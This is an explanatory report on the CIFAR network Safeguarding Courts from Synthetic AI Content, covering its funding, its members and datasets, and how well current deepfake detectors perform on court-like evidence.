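# Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content: a CIFAR Solution Network

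## What is the network for, who is in it and who pays for it?

Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content is a Canadian research network. It is building free, open-source software to help courts judge whether a photograph, document or recording is genuine or whether someone made or altered it with AI. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that runs part of Canada's national AI strategy as well as research programmes. It announced the network on 19 November 2025 and funded it for two years. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura R. Grossman of the University of Waterloo co-direct the network.

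The case for the network is largely about cost. People have always forged evidence, but a convincing forgery used to take time and money. Forgers can now work in bulk and with little effort, according to Bagheri, as reported by Brooks (2025) in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. Checking evidence has not become cheaper to match. Having an expert examine a suspect video is expensive and delays the trial, and only the largest cases can bear that, according to University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive new CIFAR grants to address AI safety* (2025). Grossman likewise told Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, that courts cannot demand an expert every time somebody offers a video in family court or small claims. The judge then has to decide by looking at the exhibit, and Grossman thinks most people without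 training cannot tell real images from fake ones.

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a civil case in Alameda County, California, is an example. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked the court for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and submitted video of a witness in support. Heaton, Cleary and Navin write in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious because the witness's face barely moved and her mannerisms seemed to repeat. Another exhibit appeared to show the same woman in a real interaction. The judge listed nine exhibits that she suspected were AI fakes or had been altered with AI, in a passage of the order reproduced by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence.

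In July 2025 she ordered the plaintiffs to explain themselves. One difficulty was the metadata, the technical details that a device stores with a file, which listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 as the device that captured one of the videos. In a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the judge pointed out that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and needs a far newer phone. In September she dismissed the lawsuit. She considered a financial penalty too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe, according to the law firm PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*.

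The judge caught this fake by eye, but it was a bad one, so the case doesn't show that courts can manage without a tool. Heaton and colleagues note that the figure in the video hardly resembled the real witness, and CivAI, the organisation Heaton works for, made a much better version with an ordinary consumer AI model. Cases become known only when somebody notices the fake, so it is hard to say how often fakes get through. Grossman told Wilbur of family disputes in which one parent offers a recording of the other screaming at the children, but few written Canadian decisions have dealt with the technology directly.

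### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Synthetic evidence is AI-generated or AI-altered material that a party offers to a court as genuine. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* gives manipulated videos, fabricated images or documents and cloned voices as examples. A party offering such material must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Canadian law requires this for electronic documents, but courts are inconsistent about whether and how they do it, as Moira Aikenhead, who teaches evidence law at the University of British Columbia, observes in UBC's *AI in the law* (2026).

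Because people know that convincing fakes exist, a party can also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, an advantage called the liar's dividend. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, warned of it in guidance that *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) dates to 20 October 2026. The Council advises judges neither to accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. One of its examples, described in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), is the Ontario case *R. v. Medow*, in which the court accepted that deepfake technology is real and improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

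A detector is software that scores how likely an item is to be AI-generated or AI-altered. It can miss a fake, or it can flag a genuine item as fake, which is a false positive. In many kinds of detection software, one of these errors is plainly worse. A spam filter, for example, does more harm by losing a real email than by letting an advertisement through. With court evidence, which error is worse depends on who offers the exhibit. An innocent defendant may go to prison if the detector misses a fake video from the prosecution, or if it flags the defendant's genuine alibi video as fake.

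A case in Florida illustrates the harm an undetected fake can do. Heaton and colleagues report that a woman spent two days in jail after her former partner allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her, and that prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. A false positive, where a detector flags genuine evidence as fake, feeds the liar's dividend, because a party who wants to discredit a true recording can point to the detector's score instead of merely asserting that the recording is fake.

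False positives can also outnumber correct warnings when few exhibits are fake, even if the detector's accuracy figures look respectable. Suppose, with invented figures, that parties offer 1,000 exhibits, 20 of them fake, and that a detector has a recall of 90 percent (the share of fakes it catches) but wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine exhibits. It would flag 18 of the 20 fakes and 98 of the 980 genuine exhibits, so about 84 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Raising the score at which the software gives a warning would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

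In CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025), Grossman described the commercial detection products then on sale as opaque, largely unreliable, prone to false positives and biased against people whose first language is not English. She said that before convicting anyone based on such a tool, she would need to know the tool's confidence level and the reasons for it.

### Where the money comes from

The federal government pays for the network through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) and CIFAR. It launched CAISI on 12 November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years (all sums are in Canadian dollars). The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and has two research streams (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). The National Research Council, a government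 research body, carries out projects that the government directs, and CIFAR funds research that scientists propose. CAISI funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory power (Lowey, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, 2025).

CIFAR's share of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's budget is $27 million, a little over half. CIFAR gave that figure on the day of the launch in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) and repeated it in January 2026 in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), a review of the programme's first year.

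The network receives $700,000 over its two years, about 2.6 percent of the $27 million. That is a large award for the programme. Davidson puts the 2025 total at $2.4 million across 12 projects, which fits the awards CIFAR announced that year: ten one-year Catalyst Grants of $100,000 each, which Brooks (2025) reported in June in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, and two networks at $700,000 each in November.

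The grant is small for the task. CIFAR's general page about these networks offers each co-director $60,000 a year, each of up to four other core members $25,000 a year, and the project up to $60,000 a year for direct costs. Those terms are for three-year networks, so the split in this one may differ. On those terms, stipends for a full team would total $220,000 a year, nearly four times the amount left to build the software. The software will also need funding for as long as courts use it, because it has to keep pace with new image generators. Within weeks of the launch, Grossman told CFJC Today that she was already thinking about how to fund the work after the grant ends.

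### What a Solution Network has to deliver

A CIFAR Solution Network is a small team from several disciplines that has to design, develop and implement a solution. CIFAR used this format before it had a safety programme, and has run networks on predicting diabetes, on medical imaging and on a data platform for women who work in agriculture in India. In November 2025, Safeguarding Courts became one of the first two Solution Networks in AI safety. The other, Mitigating Dialect Bias, works on language models that misclassify Nigerian Pidgin English as toxic or offensive.

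CIFAR invited bids for up to three more Solution Networks in 2026. Memorial University's *CIFAR*, a funding notice for the university's own researchers, lists the expected results as defined prototypes, practices and tools, both technical and governance-related. CIFAR would not consider proposals that mainly sought new knowledge or only improved an algorithm. One of the call's two streams was again about the risks of synthetic content. The rules for the 2025 competition may have differed in detail, but by this standard datasets and conference papers are intermediate results, and the network must ultimately produce something that people in the justice system can use.

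The network's statements differ on how accurate a detection tool must be. For a conviction, Grossman wants a high degree of confidence in the tool's accuracy. But the team said in Brooks's launch announcement that getting 50, 60 or 70 percent of the way to ruling out synthetic content would already go a long way for the courts. These positions are compatible if the tool screens exhibits and a person decides about them. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* describes such a plan, in which the system should support human judgment and leave the decision with people.

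Grossman told CFJC Today that people who bring AI-made videos to family court use their phones and whatever free program they can find. Detecting those videos would help with much of what courts see, even if a skilled criminal's fakes still got past. Starting with them is sensible, but free programs are improving. Heaton and colleagues needed only a popular consumer model to outdo the *Mendones* video, so amateur fakes may not stay easy to detect for long.

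### The members

The launch announcement lists six people, the maximum for a core team under CIFAR's general rules: the two co-directors, Jacquelyn Burkell, Yuntian Deng, Karen Eltis and Vered Shwartz. CIFAR lists a seventh, Mathias Lécuyer, on its page about the network, but doesn't say when or why he joined. It publishes the members' titles and research profiles but not who does what, so this report infers some of their likely roles from their earlier work.

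Bagheri is a computer scientist in Toronto's Faculty of Information. He works on information retrieval (the science behind search engines), language processing and ways to test generative AI for fairness and reliability, according to CIFAR's *Ebrahim Bagheri*. That background suits building and testing detectors. Unusually for a professor of computer science, Grossman has a law degree and a doctorate in clinical and school psychology, according to CIFAR's *Maura R. Grossman*. She became known for her work in e-discovery, the search for relevant records among what can be millions of emails and files in a lawsuit. She showed that machine learning could do this better than lawyers reading every message. She now studies AI as evidence, also teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, and speaks for the network in most of its press coverage.

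The other three computer scientists cover different parts of the technical work. Deng, an assistant professor at Waterloo and a visiting professor at the chip company NVIDIA, focuses on the project's technical side and has compared detection to hitting a moving target. Shwartz, at the University of British Columbia, works on tools to detect both deepfakes and the false statements that language models produce. She told UBC that the network hopes to combine several detectors into one tool, and that even an imperfect one might deter forgers. Lécuyer, also at British Columbia, studies privacy and robustness and prefers methods with mathematical guarantees. CIFAR's *Mathias Lécuyer* credits him with the first scalable defence with provable guarantees against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that control an AI model's output. This work is probably relevant because a forger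 with a free, open-source detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

Eltis is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who specialises in AI and cyberlaw. According to CIFAR's *Karen Eltis*, she has been senior adviser to the National Judicial Institute, and in 2024 she and Martin Felsky wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's first guidelines on the use of AI in courts. She is well placed to keep the tool in line with court procedure, and the network also plans to work with lawyers and judges on this, according to the University of Ottawa. Burkell is a psychologist in the Faculty of Information and Media Studies at Western University in Ontario. Her publications, listed in CIFAR's *Jacquelyn Burkell*, include work on how false beliefs take hold, on news coverage of deepfakes, and on what explainable AI can and cannot contribute to a judge's reasons. She will probably study how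 judges and litigants interpret the tool's scores.

The network also has an advisory board spread across North America, because Grossman wants a tool that works throughout the continent. Its members include judges and organisations that support self-represented litigants, but neither CFJC Today nor The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) names them. Heaton and colleagues find that AI-generated evidence currently comes mainly from self-represented litigants, as it did in *Mendones*. These litigants are also the least able to pay an expert when an opponent submits a fake or calls their genuine recording fake.

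### Evidence and court filings

At its launch, the network's remit covered evidence and also documents that lawyers and litigants write for the court with the help of language models such as ChatGPT, which can produce fake precedents and misstate the law. Grossman told the University of Waterloo that lawyers had cited fictitious opinions or made other misrepresentations in more than 500 cases. Heaton and colleagues divide the American cases differently, attributing over 350 to self-represented litigants and more than 200 to legal professionals.

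Generative AI can produce both invented citations and forged exhibits, which have to be checked in different ways. A clerk can look up a cited case in a legal database and find that it does not exist, but no database lists every genuine photograph of a dented car or every real receipt, so a detector has to work from traces in the file itself. The network's published work has so far focused on forged exhibits. By March 2026, Grossman had described to Wilbur a training set that pairs real documents and images with closely matched fakes. The network has since released two datasets, one of documents and one of photographs, and both concern evidence rather than filings.

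## What do the network's datasets and software show about existing detectors?

Existing detectors are too unreliable to settle whether an exhibit is genuine, judging by tests the network's researchers published in 2026. Many detectors do well on the usual test collections but much worse on unfamiliar material. On photographs like those parties bring to court, the best of four detectors caught fewer than half of the fakes and flagged more than a fifth of the genuine pictures as fake.

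The researchers released a software toolkit called DetectZoo, a document corpus and an image corpus. Bagheri, Deng, Grossman and Shwartz co-authored all three, Eltis worked on both datasets, and Burkell worked on the image corpus. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence in the Court System* (McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues) acknowledges the network's funding for the image corpus. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) has no such note after its conclusion, so it is less clear that the grant paid for the toolkit, but the image corpus team did use it to run their tests.

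### Sixty-one detectors in one toolkit

Researchers who build a detector usually publish it with their own code, test data and way of preparing files. Two published accuracy figures may differ because one team shrank its images before testing, rather than because one detector is better. DetectZoo removes many of these differences by putting 61 existing detectors (36 for text, 15 for images and 10 for audio) behind one interface. A user loads a detector by name, gives it a passage, picture or recording, and gets back a label, a score and a confidence value.

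DetectZoo also downloads 22 public datasets, runs the chosen detectors on the same items, calculates the same measures for each and records the settings so that others can repeat the test. It contains no new detection methods. The largest earlier toolkit in the comparison by Ebrahimi and colleagues has 28 detectors, all for images.

One of its main measures is ROC-AUC, which covers every threshold a user might choose. A detector flags an item as fake if the item's score is above the threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of genuine items the detector wrongly flags) at each threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

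Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated published experiments to check their versions of the detectors. Many results came close to the originals. RADAR, a text detector, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.826, against 0.829 in the earlier study. But GECScore, another text detector, scored 0.45 on a set of news texts where its developers had reported 0.89, even though the team used the developers' described settings. The team's claim that each detector reproduces its published results is therefore too strong. Either the original GECScore result depended on something the developers left out, or DetectZoo's version has a fault.

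The main finding on text is that detection depends on what the user asked the language model to do. Many text detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. This works much better when the model has written the whole text. Fast-DetectGPT, one such detector, had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on news texts that ChatGPT wrote itself, but only 0.27 on texts that ChatGPT had rewritten. A figure so far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the human text as more machine-like than the AI text. Two detectors trained on examples, ImBD and ReMoDetect, did better on the rewritten texts, scoring 0.87 and 0.93. A witness statement polished by a chatbot is closer to the rewritten texts, so a good average score is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle it.

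How hard a text is to detect also depends on which language model wrote it. Text from GPT-4o and Qwen2-7B was the hardest to detect, and text from Llama 3 was the easiest. These models are now old, and the results may not carry over to their successors.

For audio, Ebrahimi and colleagues report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. HuBERT-XLarge, a large speech model adapted for detection, had an equal error rate of zero on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of faked speech, but 11.8 percent on another collection. A related model, XLS-R-2B, had a rate of 1.2 percent on real and faked celebrity speech from the internet, the most encouraging result for realistic material in any of the three media. A phone recording of a quarrel at home may be harder to classify. The paper also describes the ASVspoof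 result inconsistently. Its main text presents the result as success on unfamiliar data, but its appendix treats the dataset as familiar and suggests that HuBERT-XLarge had overfitted to it.

The strongest image detectors combine what a general vision-language model has learned about pictures with small traces in the pixels. They outperformed other detectors on images from generators they weren't trained on. But every detector, including AIDE and SAFE, two of the strongest on other collections, did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI images from the real world, and many fell close to chance.

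DetectZoo cannot test video, the kind of exhibit that exposed the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, but Ebrahimi and colleagues plan to add video support. They warn against using the toolkit for fully automated high-stakes decisions and consider human oversight essential. They accept the risk that forgers will use the free software to refine their fakes, because they think keeping detection methods secret would not protect anyone for long.

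### Forgeries that resemble court exhibits

None of DetectZoo's 22 datasets consists of court evidence. The texts include news summaries, academic abstracts and stories from Reddit, and the image collections are general. The network's two datasets are meant to fill that gap.

*The CIFAR Synthetic Evidence Corpus for Detecting AI-Generated Evidence* describes the document corpus, which came out in June 2026. The forgeries range from documents with a single changed field to documents that AI fabricated entirely. Changing one field, such as the amount on an invoice, may be all a dishonest litigant needs, and it leaves a detector little to find because the rest of the page is genuine.

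The items for training and testing detectors come from separate sources, so that testing can expose a detector that has learned a quirk of its training source. For example, if all the genuine receipts came from one archive whose scanner left a faint grey band on every page, a detector could learn to treat the band as a sign that a receipt is genuine. It would do well on more receipts from that archive but fail on one photographed with a phone. The image corpus team took a similar precaution by drawing its surveillance pictures from two collections.

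The image corpus contains 720 genuine photographs and 785 that AI altered or fabricated. McConvey and colleagues divide the fakes almost equally between surveillance images (264), dashcam stills (255) and consumer photographs (266). They also sort them into three tiers by how much the forger changed:

- Tier 1 (349 images) changes the conditions of a scene, for example by adding snow to a dashcam picture.
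- Tier 2 (301 images) adds, removes or swaps something that matters to the case, for example by inserting a person into a surveillance picture.
- Tier 3 (135 images) has no original photograph at all, because the generator made the whole picture from a written prompt.

More than four fifths of the fakes are therefore edits of real photographs. By contrast, *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) compares 200 real evidence photographs with 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. Edits deserve attention because a litigant who already has a photograph of the car or room in question only needs to change the part that hurts the case.

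The team wrote 27 prompt templates, one for each type of change in each family of pictures, to imitate an ordinary person using a consumer image generator. In each editing prompt, they requested one change and told the generator to leave the rest of the picture alone. The main generators were OpenAI's GPT Image 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 with Nano Banana 2, and Adobe's Firefly 5. For a smaller "Hero" set, people refined the images over several rounds in Photoshop and ChatGPT to imitate a more determined forger.

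### How four detectors did

McConvey and colleagues ran four published detectors on all 1,505 pictures, without extra training and with the developers' thresholds. The table gives the results. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are fake, and accuracy is the share of all pictures that the detector labels correctly.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
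|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 0.674 | 46.9% | 22.4% | 69.6% | 61.6% |
| UnivFD | 0.643 | 33.6% | 16.8% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| DRCT | 0.621 | 23.8% | 14.1% | 64.7% | 53.5% |
| CNNSpot | 0.639 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 47.8% |

These are poor results. Calling every picture fake would be right 52 percent of the time, and DRCT barely beat that. CNNSpot flagged only four pictures as fake, and two of them were genuine. Its ROC-AUC was still close to UnivFD's, so its scores do contain some information, but the threshold its developers chose is useless for these pictures.

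The best detector, d3, had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on consumer photographs, 0.69 on surveillance images and 0.55 on dashcam stills, which is barely better than chance. A court that relied on the overall figure would trust the detector too much in a traffic accident dispute involving dashcam stills.

d3 gave Photoshop edits from the Hero set very low scores, down to 0.04, and failed to detect them. McConvey and colleagues take this as evidence that a motivated forger can defeat current systems. An ordinary forger would often succeed too, because d3 missed more than half of all the fakes, most of which came from a single prompt.

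### What a warning would be worth in court

On the corpus, where 52 percent of the pictures are fake, d3 has a precision of 70 percent, meaning that seven in ten of its flags are right. Its precision would be lower where fakes are rarer. If a court received 1,000 photographs and 50 of them (5 percent) were fake, then at the rates in the table d3 would catch about 23 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 213 of the 950 genuine pictures. Only about one flag in ten would be right.

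Neither a flag nor a pass from d3 should change a judge's view of a picture very much. A flag roughly doubles the odds that the picture is fake, whatever those odds were before. In the example, the probability rises from 5 percent to about 10 percent. A picture that passes is only slightly less likely to be fake than before, since about 27 of the 764 unflagged pictures, or 3.5 percent, would still be fakes.

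A stricter threshold probably wouldn't make the detector reliable. McConvey and colleagues don't report results at other thresholds, so this is a rough estimate. It assumes that d3's scores for genuine and fake pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, which fits its published figures fairly well. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 percent would then reduce recall to only about 5 percent. In the court with 50 fakes, the detector would catch two or three of them and still wrongly flag nine or ten genuine pictures.

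McConvey and colleagues consider casting doubt on genuine evidence the more damaging error in court, though that depends on who offers the exhibit. At its current level of performance, d3 would make both errors too often for a court.

### How much the image test can tell

All four detectors are older than the generators they were tested on, so the test doesn't show that the best available detectors fail this badly. CNNSpot dates from 2020, UnivFD from 2023, DRCT from 2024 and d3 from 2025. DetectZoo's own benchmarks used versions of d3, UnivFD and CNNSpot trained on pictures of cars, cats, chairs and horses made by ProGAN, an image generator from 2018. The image corpus team probably used the same versions, since it ran the detectors through DetectZoo. That training is unlikely to have prepared these three detectors for a street scene edited by GPT Image 2.

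The team also left out all five image detectors that Ebrahimi and colleagues found strongest: FatFormer, AIDE, SAFE, Co-SPY and C2P-CLIP. One or more of them might beat d3 on the court photographs, though the results on Chameleon are a reason not to expect too much.

McConvey and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the detectors' training on wholly generated images, which did not prepare them for small edits. This makes sense, but the paper doesn't report the results by tier that would test it. If the explanation is right, d3 should catch far more of the fully fabricated pictures than of the edited ones, which others could check with the data and code the team has released. The paper also leaves d3's method uncertain. It describes d3 as reconstructing images with a diffusion model, but according to Ebrahimi and colleagues, the d3 in DetectZoo compares a picture with copies whose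 patches it has shuffled.

McConvey and colleagues report that d3's recall ranged from 46 to 71 percent depending on the generator, but was 46.9 percent over all the fakes, which is hard to reconcile. If the three main generators had made equal numbers of images, overall recall would have been at least 54 percent. It could be as low as reported if the generator whose fakes d3 caught most often made only about 4 percent of them, or some 30 images, or if the Hero images count towards the total but not the range. The paper does not give the number of images per generator, so the 71 percent may be based on very few images.

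The corpus also has few examples of some types of edit. It has only 14 dashcam pictures with an added hazard and 19 consumer photographs with added damage, although a dishonest insurance claimant might well use either. With 19 pictures, detecting one more raises recall by about five percentage points.

The genuine photographs come from public research datasets, not from court files. The consumer pictures are from CASIA, published in 2013, and modern phones process photographs very differently, so the false positive rate on current phone pictures could be higher or lower than 22 percent. The team did not test photographs compressed by messaging apps, and the corpus contains no video. The detectors also analyzed each picture alone, whereas the judge in *Mendones* could examine metadata and compare exhibits.

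The Conference on Information and Knowledge Management (CIKM) accepted the paper for its November 2026 meeting in Rome. The paper's format fits the conference's track for datasets and software. CIKM's *Resource Papers* limits submissions in that track to four pages, which may explain some of the missing detail. Reviewers consider whether a resource is new, available and useful, but examining the data itself is optional. Acceptance is therefore better evidence that the corpus is useful than that anyone checked the detector results.

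Researchers can use the corpus to test whether newer or retrained detectors do better. They could also use it to test the network's plan to combine several algorithms in its court tool. Combining them helps only if they make different mistakes, and the paper does not report how often the four detectors missed the same fakes or flagged the same genuine pictures.

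## How is the court tool meant to work, and how has it done so far?

The network is building a free program that scores how likely an exhibit is to be fake, shows the reasons for the score and leaves the decision to a person. The network has a working system in which several algorithms vote. By 30 October 2026, Grossman had tried it twice in real-life situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to help.

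According to Wilbur, the intended users range from judges and court clerks to people who represent themselves. The team is starting with text and images and plans to add audio later. The tool would show users a confidence score and what led to it, such as odd pixels, shadows or clothing textures, or metadata with a suspicious time stamp or device, like the iPhone 6 Plus listed in *Mendones*.

Open code would address Grossman's complaint that commercial detectors are opaque, because a party who disputes a result could have someone else inspect the program and rerun it. Open code alone would not address her other complaints, which are false positives and bias against people whose first language is not English. The detectors that the network ran on its image corpus are also publicly available, and the best of them still flagged more than a fifth of the genuine photographs. To rule out language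 bias, the team would have to test the tool on genuine writing by people with different first languages.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Courts would need such a tool less if all AI content carried a mark that software could read. Google's SynthID, for example, is an invisible watermark in the content itself, and C2PA Content Credentials is a standard for attaching a cryptographic record of a file's origin. Grossman is wary of relying on either. She told Wilbur that people can remove a watermark from a fake or add one to a genuine file to confuse viewers, and that getting a universal standard into every phone and camera will take years.

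The European Broadcasting Union, or EBU (2026), reviewed the checkers that technology companies offer the public, and its findings mostly support her. The checkers from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance each recognise only content from that company's own tools, so a court might have to try all four. Google's failed on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image, and Reuters found that Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Generators that people run on their own computers can leave out the watermark. *Can You Trust What You See?* points out that a forger can also use such a generator to repaint a watermarked picture slightly, which removes the mark without visibly changing the picture.

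Still, the checks are free, and the forgers Grossman has in mind are amateurs. Someone who asks ChatGPT to add a dent to a photograph of a car and emails the result to the court may well leave OpenAI's watermark in it. Finding that watermark would be much stronger evidence than a high score from d3, though its absence would mean very little. It would make sense for the court tool to look for watermarks first, but Grossman hasn't said in public descriptions of the tool whether it will.

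### A vote among detectors

Grossman told The Canadian Press that the system combines state-of-the-art algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated. She did not name the algorithms, and the article doesn't give their number or the majority needed for a consensus.

As a hypothetical example of how voting can help, suppose five detectors are each right about 70 percent of items and make their mistakes independently. The majority will then be right about 84 percent of the time. A court may not want to rely on a three-to-two vote, so suppose at least four detectors must agree. Voting then leaves 44 percent of items undecided, but the answers it does give are right about 94 percent of the time.

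The gain depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Suppose each detector is still right 70 percent of the time, but on half of the items all five respond to the same trace and give the same answer. On the other half, they are independent as before.

| Illustration with five detectors | Majority is right | At least four agree | Right when at least four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84% | 56% | 94% |
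| Same answer on half of the items | 77% | 78% | 79% |

When detectors share errors, the committee reaches a decision more often, but those decisions are less accurate. When at least four detectors agree, they are wrong about one time in five if they share errors and about one time in eighteen if their errors are independent.

A simple vote also ignores each detector's confidence and depends on where each threshold is set. CNNSpot classified almost every picture in the image corpus as genuine, so it would almost always vote "real".

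### The two attempts

Grossman said it was proving hard to make the tool work as well in the real world as it seems to in the lab. The network has not published lab figures for the combined system. The Canadian Press doesn't report whether she tried it on pictures, documents or recordings, whether they came from actual court cases, or whether anyone knew which ones were AI-generated.

Split votes would become more common if each detector were less accurate on unfamiliar material. In the earlier example of five independent detectors, four of which must agree, only 8 percent of items stay undecided if each detector is right 90 percent of the time, but 58 percent do if each is right 60 percent of the time. The chance of two undecided items in a row is less than one in a hundred in the first case and about one in three in the second. So if each attempt involved a single item, the two failures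 are some evidence that the detectors do much worse outside the laboratory, though they are far too few to estimate how often the tool would help.

A split vote does less harm than a unanimous mistake, because the judge at least knows that the tool has not settled the matter.

Grossman attributes part of the difficulty to what happens to a file before it reaches court. Social media sites compress pictures and usually strip the metadata, and the data changes again when people forward the file by email. By the time somebody sues, perhaps three years later, the original is probably gone. The tool then has no metadata to examine, and compression may also have damaged the traces in the pixels.

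Lost originals also complicate advice that Grossman gave before the network existed. In *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025), she suggested that judges ask whether the original copy or device is missing and whether the explanation for its disappearance is complicated or implausible. The second question is more useful, because honest people also lose or replace their phones.

### When detectors make the same mistakes

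*Can You Trust What You See?*, a Université de Montréal study independent of the network, measured how much different AI models' errors overlap. Its dataset, SLED-1400, starts with 200 genuine photographs of things at issue in civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o wrote a prompt describing each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from every prompt, which gave 1,200 fakes. The team showed 136 people without forensic training 20 pictures each, half of them fake. Four general-purpose AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged the whole dataset.

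People were right 64.8 percent of the time and mistook genuine photographs for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for genuine ones. They did worst on genuine receipts, calling 51 percent of them fake, often because of creases and warping that real receipts have. The AI models never called a genuine photograph fake, but they caught just 44 percent of the fakes on average, and only 5.9 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect. Because the test included only 200 genuine photographs, the models' true false positive rate could still be up to about 1.5 percent.

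Combining these four models would add little, because they tend to miss the same fakes. All four missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, only about 9.9 percent would have gotten past all four. The correlation between any two models' results was between 0.66 and 0.84, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they were right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

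Much of this overlap arises because some generators' pictures are hard for every model to detect. Calculations from the published detection rates for each generator show that about 29 percent of the fakes would escape all four models even if the models' errors on any one generator's pictures were independent. This should not reassure a court, because a forger can choose a generator that all four models detect poorly.

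Adding people to the committee would help more, since their errors correlated only weakly with the models' (0.26 to 0.34). On 18.8 percent of the pictures, people were right and most of the models were wrong. The reverse was true on 10.4 percent, and both groups were wrong on 15.2 percent. These results support the network's plan to leave the decision with a person, but the participants are an imperfect stand-in for judges because they saw each picture without testimony or other exhibits and knew in advance that some were fake.

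In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) test a combined detector that they built. It merges five scores from three open detectors with a trained model rather than a vote. On 2,000 pictures of faces, the combination did no better than its best single member. Retraining the merging step on the same kind of pictures produced a small gain. On 80 screenshots, they could not show that the combination or any of its members beat chance. Neither collection includes a controlled sample of images from modern generators, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detector would identify current fakes.

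The software faults that Singh and colleagues found matter more for a court. When four of the five scores were missing and the remaining one indicated that the picture was genuine, the system put the probability of AI generation at 99.85 percent. Another fault caused the same document to receive a probability of 100 percent on one run and 2 percent on another. They found that requiring scores from at least two detectors of different designs would have prevented the first error. The court tool will need a similar rule, because parties will give it damaged files and odd formats, and an opponent will run the test again.

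### Scores and reasons for a judge

The tool's confidence score must also match how often it is right, so that when it reports 80 percent confidence, it is right in about 80 percent of such cases. In the Montréal study, GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time when it rated its confidence at 5 out of 7, but only 29 percent of the time when it chose 7. This is partly because six sevenths of the pictures were fake, so a model that leans towards calling pictures real was bound to look overconfident.

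The explanations were also weak. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96 percent of the time it used stock phrases, such as "the textures look natural," without naming a specific feature that a judge could check. The network's plan to point to particular anomalies is better, if those anomalies actually produced the score.

Grossman also told The Canadian Press that somebody would have to explain the tool's result in court, "to testify why they think what they think". If that person has to be an expert, the tool will save much less money than intended.

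### Would a partial tool help family courts?

In a Canadian Press story that CFJC Today republished in December 2025, Deng said the team will have to keep working on the tool after building it, because better generators will keep making detection harder. On SLED-1400, for example, the four AI models detected 40 percent of the pictures from Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image but only 6 percent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which belongs to the next generation. Google built the first for speed and the second as its flagship, so age may not account for the whole difference.

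Grossman says a tool that catches only amateur fakes would still help family courts, and she thinks two years is enough to build a "minimum viable product". But a fake that is easy to make can still be hard to detect. The detector d3 missed more than half of the fakes in the image corpus, which imitates ordinary people using consumer programs.

Newer detectors have trouble with everyday fakes as well. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems, including specialised detectors and general-purpose AI models, on 600 publicly circulated pictures that were made or edited with AI and 638 genuine photographs. CO-SPY and AIDE, two of the strong detectors missing from the network's own image test, did barely better than chance. On 37 percent of the fakes, at least three quarters of the systems answered "real".

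One of these pictures is very close to what a small court might see. Somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from it, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both flagged the edited version and accepted the original.

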